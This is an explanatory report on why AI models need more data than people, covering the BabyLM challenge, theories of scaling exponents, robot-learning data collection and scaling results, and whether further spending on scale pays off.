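The BabyLM Challenge began in 2023. Its two main English tracks limit the training text to 10 million or 100 million words, and entrants may use almost any kind of model. Since 2025 the organizers have also limited the total a model reads, counting repeats, to ten times its track's word limit. Charpentier and colleagues explain that a child would not realistically hear the same text dozens or hundreds of times. Bazin and colleagues think even ten passes give models an advantage, since a child hears each sentence only once.

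The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT from 2024, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score around 90%, and their combined judgments reach 96%.

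The models do much worse on constructions that are rare in what children hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, although moving the first would be a simpler rule. Children learn this reliably. A small GPT-2 model hardly beat chance at forming questions after training on 10 million words, and it did no better after 50 million.

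The type of text doesn't seem to explain why models need more data than people. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent difference between models trained on speech to children and models trained on Wikipedia. They conclude that experiments with language models haven't yet shown that a learner can do without an inborn grammar, but they don't conclude that children must have one.

Entrants submitted 32 models in 2025. The best new entry in the 100-million-word track scored 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. In the smaller track, the best entry scored 58.3, above GPT-BERT's 57.3. More compute didn't reliably raise scores in either track. Some models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but scored below it on tests of understanding. Charpentier and colleagues highlight a study of conversational norms, such as giving relevant answers,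 in which models trained on 100 million words performed well below children.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their autonomous AI research system, Qiushi Engine, developed the top-scoring model in the 10-million-word track. This is based on a public ranking from 8 September 2026, not the official list of awards. The model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best model from anyone else. The system raised its own previous score by 0.23 points, partly by hiding more of the nearby words that give an answer away, so that the model had to use earlier parts of the passage.

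The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. Their grammar scores are lower than GPT-BERT's 81% in 2024, perhaps because of the limit on repeats and because teams now aim for a good average over many tests. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% by early May.

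After four years, the competition has produced better small models but none that learns as efficiently as a child. But most entrants are small academic teams, and the large AI companies may have better methods that they haven't published.

### The theory that text has many dimensions

In DeepMind's formula, extra text lowers the loss slowly because the exponent *b* is small, about 0.37 in the corrected fit. One theory explains small exponents through geometry. Suppose you want to predict temperature from altitude alone. Doubling the number of evenly spaced measurements halves the gaps between them. If temperature also depends on latitude, halving the gaps in both directions takes four times as many measurements. With *d* independent quantities, it takes 2^*d* times as many.

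The number of independent ways in which the data vary is called their intrinsic dimension. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived an exponent of about 4/*d* for model size. The same reasoning works for data:

1. With *D* examples, the typical gap between neighbouring ones shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*).
2. If the model fills each gap with a straight line and the true relation is a smooth curve, its error is proportional to the square of the gap.
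3. The reducible loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as *D*^(−4/*d*).

With 4 dimensions, doubling the data halves the reducible loss. With 40 dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as much data.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the prediction with networks trained to imitate other networks, whose dimension they could control. Language is harder to test because nobody can count its dimensions directly. If the exponent equals 4/*d*, OpenAI's 2020 exponent for model size implies more than 50 dimensions, while DeepMind's corrected exponents imply 11 or 12. Most of the difference comes from whether researchers subtract the irreducible loss.

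*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) tests this more directly, using language models with 125 million parameters trained on web text, database code and simple stories. The estimated dimension of each dataset predicted its data exponent. But the paper's theory gives an exponent of 2/*d* for model size instead of 4/*d*. The constant depends on how smooth you assume the relation to be, so a rough match with the data is less impressive.

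If this theory is right, a better learner would ignore differences that don't affect the next word. If that reduced the effective dimension from 40 to 20, halving the loss would take 32 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) suggests intrinsic dimension as a target for designing better networks. No design could remove the dimensions that the next word depends on. But the theory assumes that a model learns by filling in between examples, and a learner that found an exact rule could avoid this, just as someone who understands addition doesn't need examples spread over all possible sums.

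### The theory that most skills and facts are rare

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or the skill of closing a bracket, and that models first learn the pieces that text uses most often. If the frequencies of these pieces follow a power law, as word frequencies do, the loss does too.

In a hypothetical case, each training example uses one piece of knowledge, and the piece ranked *k* in frequency appears in a fraction 0.383/*k*^1.5 of the examples. The most common piece appears in 38% of them and the hundredth in about 0.04%. The model learns a piece after 100 examples that use it.

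| Training examples | Pieces learned | Share of new examples that use an unlearned piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 245 | 4.9% |
| 1 billion | 24,500 | 0.49% |
| 1 trillion | 2,450,000 | 0.049% |

Every thousandfold increase in data cuts the error by a factor of ten. That is an exponent of one third, close to the one DeepMind found. The model learns a huge number of things from the later increases, but each is so rare that it hardly affects the average error.

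Suppose a better learner needs to see each piece only once. With a million examples, it learns about 5,300 pieces and has an error of 1.1%, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary learner, which would need 100 million examples to do as well. The better learner needs 100 times less data at every scale, but its exponent is still one third, because the exponent comes from the frequencies in the text.

Even this learner can't know a fact that is missing from its data, and a piece used once in ten million examples will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The only way around this is to work out rare pieces from common ones, as someone who knows how English forms the past tense can produce "defenestrated" without having heard it. A learner that did this for many pieces would need to see fewer of them directly, and its error could fall faster than the table suggests.

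The BabyLM results on question formation are consistent with this theory. The small models learn common grammar well but fail on a rare construction that children get right, perhaps because children derive it from something more general. We can't tell from the theory whether they do this through a better learning method or with inborn help.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for evidence in real language models. They grouped a model's predictions into skills by how each prediction would change the model's parameters, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the power law the theory requires. The theory also explains how an individual ability can appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly.

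Both theories may be partly right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes one model in which data can form either many separate clusters or one connected whole. When the clusters dominate, the result resembles Michaud and colleagues' theory. Otherwise, the geometric limit applies.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Both theories are about learning that changes a model's parameters. A trained model can also learn from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If you tell a chatbot that the plural of the invented word "wug" is "wugim" and the plural of "dax" is "daxim", those two examples are enough for it to give "blickim" as the plural of "blick". None of its parameters change, so it can't apply the rule in a new conversation unless someone supplies the examples again.

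Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task. They tested whether each learner could apply the rule to new cases and whether it could recall earlier ones. People and transformers responded very similarly to changes in how diverse and how repetitive the training examples were. This suggests that both kinds of learning depend on similar conditions in people and transformers, but it doesn't show that people and transformers need equal amounts of data.

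In-context learning seems efficient only if you leave out the data used in pretraining. The BabyLM organizers wanted to test models with instructions and examples in a prompt, but found that training on 100 million words, the larger BabyLM limit, was too little for this to work reliably. They cite evidence that induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier match in the text and copy what followed it, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least 19 times the 100-million-word limit. By contrast, Frank points out that even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game.

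### Whether the gap calls for new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, thinks the gap is fundamental. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He said models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

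Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because even a five-year-old can recognize cars well. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us specifically for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning than models do. He therefore expects 100 times more scale to make a difference but not to transform everything, and he thinks progress now depends on research.

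The argument is persuasive against the idea that evolution gave people detailed knowledge of every subject, but weaker against the idea that mathematics and programming draw on older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning. Sutskever also said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether they would work. He acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make the gap harder to close.

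Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that pretraining takes far more data than human learning and calls this a puzzle. But he told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining lies between evolution and a person's learning on the spot, and that in-context learning lies between people's long-term and short-term learning. By this account, a model starts with almost nothing and must learn in training what evolution gave people, so comparing its whole training with a childhood is misleading, and the fair comparison is between a trained model and an educated adult facing the same new task.

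There is good evidence that trained models can learn new tasks quickly. The agents in ByteDance's EdgeBench study, for example, kept improving at unfamiliar tasks without any change to their parameters. Leading models also perform within the human range on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, where each puzzle requires working out a rule from a few examples. And people do worse when their background knowledge doesn't help, as in a video game where ladders and enemies have been made unrecognizable.

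The strongest evidence for Sutskever's view is how much data pretrained models need when the learning has to change their parameters. Kim and colleagues used 4 billion tokens to improve a pretrained Llama model at mathematics. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 20 years to read that much. Khatri and colleagues' RL runs used about 52,000 mathematics problems, with many attempts at each. If pretraining had fully made up for evolution, a model shouldn't need so much more practice than a student to improve at mathematics.

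These models were fairly small, and the best models of late 2026 probably learn more from each example. Kaplan's statement that better methods have driven most recent progress fits Sutskever's view that research matters more than scale. But Anthropic hasn't said whether those methods need less text or only less compute. To find out, a company could train models on the same 100 million words with its methods from 2023 and from 2026, then compare the models' losses on new text.

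Patel also asked Sutskever about continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while it is in use. In-context learning provides this only while the relevant experience, or notes about it, stays in the prompt. A new employee can remember a correction for years after hearing it once. For a model to retain the correction without notes, a developer has to change its parameters, and models learning this way are still much less efficient than people.

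## Robot learning, where training data is scarce

Language models can succeed despite poor data efficiency because people had already written trillions of words for other purposes. Robots have no similar supply. A robot learning to fold shirts, for example, needs recordings of the exact movements involved, and hardly anyone made them until robotics companies began paying for them.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

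The usual method is imitation learning, in which a person does a task many times and a model learns to copy the movements. Each recording is a demonstration. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes a common way to make one, teleoperation, in which a person moves a real robot with a set of controls. Training then resembles pretraining on text:

1. While the person guides the robot, a computer records the robot's position and the pictures from its cameras.
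2. The training software gives the model the position and pictures from one moment.
3. The model predicts what the robot did next, for example as a set of joint angles.
4. The software compares this with the real movement and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference.

When the trained model controls a robot, small errors can build up. If the gripper drifts two centimetres, the cameras show a view that may not appear in any demonstration, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. One remedy is DAgger, in which a person corrects the robot when it goes wrong and the corrections become new training data.

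Web video is plentiful but lacks much of what a robot has to learn. Text contains the tokens a language model must predict, but a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard the fingers squeeze or which motor commands would make a robot move the same way. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, point out that data linking a robot's actions to their physical results doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. They add that physical conditions multiply. Ten objects, ten camera positions and ten kinds of lighting make 1,000 combinations, and practice with one doesn't guarantee success with another.

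### How long it would take to collect enough

Yao Maoqing, a figure in the Chinese robotics industry, said in July 2026 that robots would need about 100 million hours of data. Teleoperation produces at most 24 hours of data per robot per day, and someone has to be at the controls the whole time. This is how long two fleets would take, if "working hours" means eight hours a day for 250 days a year:

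| Fleet | Working hours | Day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots | 50 years | 11 years |
| 100,000 robots | 6 months | 6 weeks |

A larger fleet saves time, but the labour required is 50,000 person-years whatever the fleet's size. At invented prices of $20 an hour for operators and $20,000 per robot, the larger fleet would cost $2 billion in wages and $2 billion in robots. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful. If half were useful, the times and the wages would double.

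The robotics company Generalist has one of the largest collections of robot training data. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. At 10,000 hours a week, the collection would take about 190 years to reach 100 million hours. But by April 2026 it had passed 500,000 hours, and if it kept doubling every five or six months, it would reach 100 million in three to four years.

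Nobody has shown that 100 million hours of data is the right target. How much a robot needs depends on what the data contains and how well the model learns from it. Most companies with large datasets no longer rely on teleoperation alone.

### Substitutes for teleoperation

Video of people at work is the cheapest substitute for robot data. Dyna Robotics uses first-person video, which shows roughly what a robot's own cameras would see. But the video doesn't record forces or motor commands, and a five-fingered hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't.

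A person can use a hand-held robot gripper with a camera attached to record movements that a robot could copy more directly. The person does the task in an ordinary kitchen or office, and software works out the gripper's path from the video. This requires no robot, but the software can lose track of the gripper's position when the camera faces blank surfaces, and the recorded paths contain small errors. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90% of the demonstrations collected this way were usable. A person can also move the gripper in ways that a robot's arm can't follow.

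Simulation can produce more training data as a company adds chips, but a model that works in simulation often fails on a real robot. This problem is called the "sim-to-real gap." Simulators model rigid blocks fairly well but handle cloth, cables and friction poorly. Someone also has to build each scene.

Developers can also use data from other kinds of robots. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models, tested how much this helped its π0.5 model. It had only about 400 hours of data from the mobile robots used in the test. The model followed instructions 86% of the time when trained on all the data, 74% without the data from different kinds of robots, and 66% without the data from stationary robots in other homes. Leaving out pictures and text from the web made no difference on this test, which used familiar kinds of objects.

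*Mind to Hand* (2025), a paper from the robot maker Astribot, reports that first training a model on data from many robots made it better at handling objects in rooms it had never seen. The model completed 93% of the pick-and-place tasks in which it had gone for the right object, compared with 87% without that training. But the same training made it worse at understanding unfamiliar instructions, such as one to move "the animal that eats bamboo". Astribot restored this ability with a further stage of training in which the model reasoned in words before acting.

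Many developers mix these sources. In *LDA-1B*, for example, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on more than 30,000 hours of mixed data.

Finally, a robot can learn while it works. This data comes from the conditions the customer cares about, but the robot must be useful before anyone will deploy it, and it practises only the tasks it has been sold to do. A mistake can also break something. Nie and colleagues try to get more from each experience by storing skills outside the model's parameters. In their system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a few demonstrations to divide the task into subgoals. For each subgoal, it writes a routine that looks at the scene, acts and checks the result. Routines that work go into a library, and notes on failures go into a separate memory.

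With no further training, this system succeeded 99.9% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and 92.4% on a version with altered conditions. Its main drawback is that it is slower than an ordinary robot model on unfamiliar tasks, because GPT-6 Astra has to reason and call tools repeatedly. Nie and colleagues propose that errors on new tasks will fall as a power law in the amount of reusable experience, but this is still a hypothesis.

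### Variety matters more than repetition

Lin and colleagues tested which kinds of demonstrations are worth collecting. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and scored more than 15,000 attempts by real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and picking up a computer mouse to put it on its pad. Testers gave each step up to three points, and the researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1. To limit bias, they picked the model for each attempt at random.

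In the first experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one room, trained 21 models on different subsets, and tested them on eight new objects. Models trained on eight objects scored above 0.8 on both tasks, and those trained on all 32 scored above 0.9. Generalizing to new rooms was harder. When each of 32 rooms had its own object, training on a quarter of the demonstrations worked almost as well as training on all of them.

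The gap between a model's score and a perfect score followed a power law in the number of objects, rooms, or room-and-object pairs. The exponents ranged from about 0.45 to 0.84, so halving the gap took between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many. Extra demonstrations in the same rooms with the same objects soon stopped helping. With 16 rooms and 64 objects, scores levelled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 available demonstrations.

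They therefore advise collecting data in as many rooms as possible, with one object in each and about 50 demonstrations per room. To test this, four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations of two new tasks in 32 rooms. In eight new rooms with new objects, the robot folded towels successfully 87.5% of the time and unplugged chargers 90% of the time. These results are encouraging because conditions multiply, as Nie and colleagues point out, and 32 rooms cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations.

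A robot can apparently learn much of what it needs to see from web data, even though it can't learn the movements that way. The vision network in Lin and colleagues' robot had already learned from a very large collection of web images. When they trained the same network from scratch, the water-pouring score dropped from 0.90 to 0.03.

Each of these models does only one simple task, and each power law is based on six data points. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 room-and-object pairs, but they haven't tested this. Their formula has no floor, because six points were too few to estimate one.

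A later study, *Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), suggests that success rates may have an upper limit. The team collected 6,400 demonstrations of four tasks, such as fetching a particular drink from a shelf. Their software draws a box around the target in the camera image, so the model doesn't have to find it from a written instruction. Training on more kinds of objects helped, but the gains shrank as success rates approached a limit. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time in cluttered scenes. If the same happens in Lin and colleagues' tasks, the forecast of 1,191 pairs is too optimistic.

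Astribot tested whether Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for the declining value of repeated text also works for robot data. It kept the model's size fixed and trained on the same pick-and-place recordings for more and more passes. The formula's predictions came close to the measured error in all three tests:

- In the first, the training and test pictures were of the same kind.
- In the second, Astribot altered the lighting and viewpoint of the test pictures only, and the model did poorly.
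- In the third, it altered the training pictures as well, which made the model cope better with the changes.

A developer can use the formula to judge when another pass over the data is no longer worthwhile, and can add some variety by editing existing pictures. But Astribot measured how well the model predicted recorded movements, not how often a robot succeeded. Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often doesn't match performance on a real robot, so Astribot's result doesn't show how much repetition helps a robot succeed.

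### What 327 papers say about adding data

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for scaling laws in 327 papers on robot models. Only 13% of the papers contained any scaling study. Where a study had at least three measurements, they fitted a power law, with a floor, to the failure rate. This table shows their average exponents for data, with the increase in data each one implies for halving the reducible part of the failure rate:

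| Tasks | Average exponent | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.389 | 6 times as much |
| All | 0.276 | 12 times as much |
| Unfamiliar | 0.155 | 88 times as much |

Sartor and Thompson use the median exponent, 0.217, and conclude that doubling performance takes about 24 times as much data. They estimate that it would also take a model 56 times as large, or 736 times as much compute, though the compute figure comes from a single paper.

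The median of the studies' best success rates was 70%. Raising that to 99% means making failures 30 times rarer. Assuming the failure rate has no floor, this takes about six million times as much data at the median exponent, and about 6,000 times as much even at the exponent for familiar tasks. Factories often need better than 99%, so collecting more of the same demonstrations can't be enough.

These averages are rough, partly because many of the studies had at most three measurements. The formula has three constants, so it can fit that few almost perfectly even if the true relation is different. Sartor and Thompson also left out results with exponents outside 0 to 1. When they kept only the closer fits, the exponent for unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.155 to 0.215, which cuts the necessary increase in data from 88-fold to about 25-fold.

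They also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, based on comparing failure rates on robot tasks with OpenAI's 2020 exponents for prediction loss. These measures are hard to compare because task success can rise much faster than prediction loss falls, and OpenAI's exponents were low partly because its formulas had no minimum loss above zero.

### Fine tasks run into a limit

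Many factory jobs happen in a fixed place with known parts, so variety matters less than precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied three such tasks in simulation. In one, a robot arm pushes a square peg into a square hole, and the researchers varied the gap between peg and hole from 10 millimetres down to 4. They found that the number of demonstrations, *N*, needed for a given success rate follows

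log *N* = *m*/(*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *P* is the gap, *m* and *n* are fitted constants, and *c* is the finest precision the system can approach. As *P* gets close to *c*, the necessary number of demonstrations grows without limit. For the peg task, *c* was 2.35 millimetres. With the constants for a 50% success rate, the formula gives these increases:

| Change in the gap | Increase in demonstrations |
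|---|---|
| 10 mm to 5 mm | 8 times |
| 5 mm to 4 mm | 7 times |
| 4 mm to 3 mm | 3,000 times |

The last row lies outside the range of the experiments. Many of the other values of *N* are also extrapolated from runs with far fewer demonstrations. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of gap and amount of data, which adds to the uncertainty in the exact figures, but the sharp rise in *N* as the gap narrows is plausible.

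The limit depends on the equipment and the demonstrations. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, *c* rose to 3.85 millimetres, so by this formula no number of demonstrations would let that robot handle a gap of 3.5 millimetres. Better demonstrations lowered *c* to 1.27 millimetres. The original demonstrations came from a program that made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5-millimetre gap. The better ones came from a program that pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. The researchers kept only the successful attempts from both programs, and the model learned better from the second program's because the right movement at each moment was clearer.

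For work like this, a company may gain more from a second camera or cleaner demonstrations than from a much larger set of them. The researchers have not yet confirmed the scaling law on a real robot.

### Generalist's three models

Generalist works at a far larger scale than the academic studies. It pretrains its models on recordings from devices that people wear while doing ordinary activities in homes, warehouses and factories, then trains them further on a particular robot and task.

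In November 2025, Generalist reported that its GEN-0 models showed a power law between the amount of pretraining data and later error in predicting movements. More pretraining data helped on all 16 sets of tasks it tested. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. Because prediction error can be misleading, Generalist also compared models on real robots, without telling evaluators which model they were evaluating. Success rates rose with pretraining data. Generalist gave compute only relative to its largest run, so outsiders can't compare GEN-0's compute use with that of other models.

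Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. It reports that average success rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99%, with about one hour of robot data for each task. The averages match the results for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

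This is strong evidence that pretraining on people's movements helps robots, because the models without it did so badly. It doesn't show that more data caused the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. The dataset had only about doubled. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, that would cut failures by about 14%, but they fell by 97%. Generalist also used more compute, better pretraining methods, RL and human guidance, and it hasn't published the effect of each.

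Generalist says that not every task it tried reached a 99% success rate, but it doesn't say how many fell short. Even 99% may be too low for some customers. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or up to 300 an hour, so at that rate someone would have to deal with about three failures an hour. Generalist also shows the robot folding more than 200 boxes in a row without help. At a 99% success rate, a run that long would happen about 13% of the time, so either the robot is more reliable than that or this was one of its better runs.

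In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot could attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory, much as an example goes into a chatbot's prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet.

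Training on five minutes of demonstrations, about 50 of them, raised this to 83%. The training updated the parameters only ten times and changed them by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model mostly adapted skills it already had. Generalist had not trained it specifically to learn from examples in its memory. In some cases, the example could come from a simulator, or from a person doing the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras.

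Those few seconds followed more than eight months of pretraining, so GEN-1.5 doesn't show that robots learn as efficiently as people overall. Generalist also gives no success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration, so it's hard to tell how much the robot learned from watching. The company says that skills learned this way are more brittle than those from further training. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* notes that these skills also don't last, because the model's parameters stay the same.

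### A million hours of human video

Dyna Robotics made a cleaner test of the amount of data. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter article, it pretrained its DYNA-2 model on four amounts of first-person human video. It then gave each version some robot training and tested it on 14 tasks:

| Hours of video | Overall score | Turning a lockbox key |
|---|---|---|
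| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

Dyna also tested a separate set of 39 tasks before any robot training, and scores on those tasks rose with more video too. Video without motor commands can therefore teach a model something useful about movement.

A developer who stopped at 100,000 hours would have concluded that video didn't help with key-turning at all. If key-turning is one of the 14 tasks and all count equally, its jump accounts for more than six of the eight points gained overall between 100,000 and a million hours, and the other 13 tasks hardly improved.

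Dyna Robotics describes this as the first true scaling law in robotics, although Generalist had already made a similar claim about GEN-0, and Lin and colleagues had published a robotics scaling law a year before that. Dyna now aims for 10 million hours of video. The overall score has risen by about 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. At that rate, it would reach about 64% at 10 million hours and 75% at Yao's 100 million. If the shortfall from a perfect score follows a power law instead, the score at 100 million hours would be about 67%. Four measurements are too few for a precise forecast, but they suggest that Dyna will need better methods as well as more video.

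### Whether scale will be enough

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models. *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* divides that path into three stages. Developers trained language models first on whatever text they could find, then on carefully chosen text, and finally with RL. Vedder places robotics between the first two stages and calls it "science rich and data poor". Researchers already know from language models that scale and data quality matter, but they have no robot dataset comparable to the internet to start from. He cites GPT-6 Astra as a sign of progress. It learned partly from first-person video and teleoperation data and can control robots on basic tasks without training for them.

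Vedder doesn't think more imitation will be enough. Robots trained only by imitation are still unreliable, and he considers it impractical for people to correct them by hand on every new task. He proposes copying real situations into a conventional simulator, letting the model practise there with RL, and then putting it back on a real robot. He is highly confident in this plan, but it depends on closing the sim-to-real gap. RL needs a reliable score, and a simulator with slightly wrong friction could reward a grip that would drop the object in real life.

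Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that companies can collect enough data soon. In a 2025 article he described a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. The figure is about right for Llama 3, whose 11 trillion words of training text would take about 84,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Dyna's million hours equal 114 years, and Yao's 100 million hours equal about 11,400 years.

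An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of movement, though, and a robot that packs boxes doesn't need training data as broad as a language model's. Lin and colleagues got useful results from one afternoon of recording per pair of tasks. Goldberg's argument is stronger against a robot that can do anything in any home than against one with a limited job. He also proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they collect data while they work. GEN-1's results suggest that learned models could also make some robots good enough to sell, in which case the two approaches would support each other.

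Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, objects to the kind of data companies are collecting to train robots. He argued in a 2025 essay that human dexterity depends on touch, with about 17,000 sensors in the skin of each hand, and that video leaves this information out. People with numb fingertips become very clumsy even though they can see well. If Brooks is right, more video will improve robots only up to a limit, and getting past it will require touch data.

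Results from 2026 count against the strongest form of this view. DYNA-2 learned to turn a key, a task in which people rely on touch, after pretraining on video alone and then some robot training. Recordings can also benefit from touch even when they contain no touch data. People wearing Generalist's devices can feel what they are holding, so their movements already respond to a slipping object, whereas a teleoperator often feels nothing.

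But a robot that has only cameras can't respond to a slip it can't see. The peg experiments showed that more demonstrations can't always make up for a missing sensor, although the missing sensor in that case was a camera. Touch also matters for Vedder's plan, because a simulator has to calculate the forces between a gripper and an object, and developers need measurements of real contact to check those calculations.

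## Whether further gains are worth what they cost

Collecting more training data to improve a robot's grip is worthwhile financially only if the improvement brings in more money than the data cost. The same is true of language models, where the sums are far larger. An investor can't tell from scaling laws whether the spending will pay off, because that depends on how much more people will pay for a better model.

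### Altman's case for spending more

Sam Altman made the best-known argument for continued spending in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025. It has three parts:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
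3. The social and economic value of intelligence grows super-exponentially, which means that each equal step multiplies the value by more than the last step did.

From the third claim, Altman concludes that exponentially growing investment has no reason to stop in the near future.

In the first claim, Altman accepts the critics' main point, that each equal gain in capability requires multiplying resources by the same factor. The second claim is about the price users pay, and there is now good evidence on it. Whether investors get their money back depends on the third claim, for which Altman gives no figures.

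### How fast value has to grow

Suppose that a company's first model costs $100 million and earns $300 million over its lifetime, and that each later model costs ten times as much as the one before. This table shows what the models earn, in billions of dollars, under three assumptions about value:

| Model | Cost | Value triples each time | Value grows tenfold each time | Value grows 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 8-fold, and so on |
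|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.7 | 30 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 8.1 | 300 | 19 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 24 | 3,000 | 307 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 73 | 30,000 | 9,830 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 219 | 300,000 | 629,000 |

If each model costs ten times as much as the last and the first earns three times its cost, a company whose models only triple in value each time loses money from the second model onward, even though value is growing exponentially. If value also grows tenfold, every model earns three times its cost.

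The last column is super-exponential, as Altman claims. But the spending pays off only with the seventh model, which costs $100 trillion, or nearly a year of the whole world's output. Before that, the company loses almost $1 trillion on five unprofitable models in a row. Super-exponential growth is therefore not enough. Each step also has to multiply value by about as much as it multiplies cost, and this has to happen before investors give up.

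If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, the first and third claims together mean that value eventually grows faster than resources do. Revenue, wages and prices can provide evidence for or against this economic claim, so testing it doesn't require measuring intelligence.

Better methods reduce how fast value must grow to keep up with spending on compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company that increases its effective compute tenfold each year needs only about 1.7 times as much actual compute as the year before, so value has to grow only 1.7-fold a year. But competitors usually get similar improvements, which limits what the company can charge.

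### Objections to the cost of each step

Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that needing exponentially more resources is typical of brute force, such as trying every possible solution one by one. The visible jumps between GPT generations don't impress him, because people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources in any other part of life. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited a puzzle given to a preview version of o3. He thought someone online would solve it for less than $5, and his ten-year-old could do it.

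Epoch AI replied that the cost of a given ability falls quickly, by its rough estimate five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI acknowledges that the decline may slow, because very small models may never make good general agents, and benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. The reply holds for the cost of using AI, but it doesn't address the cost of training the first model that can do the task, which is the cost Altman's third claim has to justify.

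Sara Hooker, a former head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in her 2025 essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling" that the return from making models larger is declining. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones from only about a year earlier. For example, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

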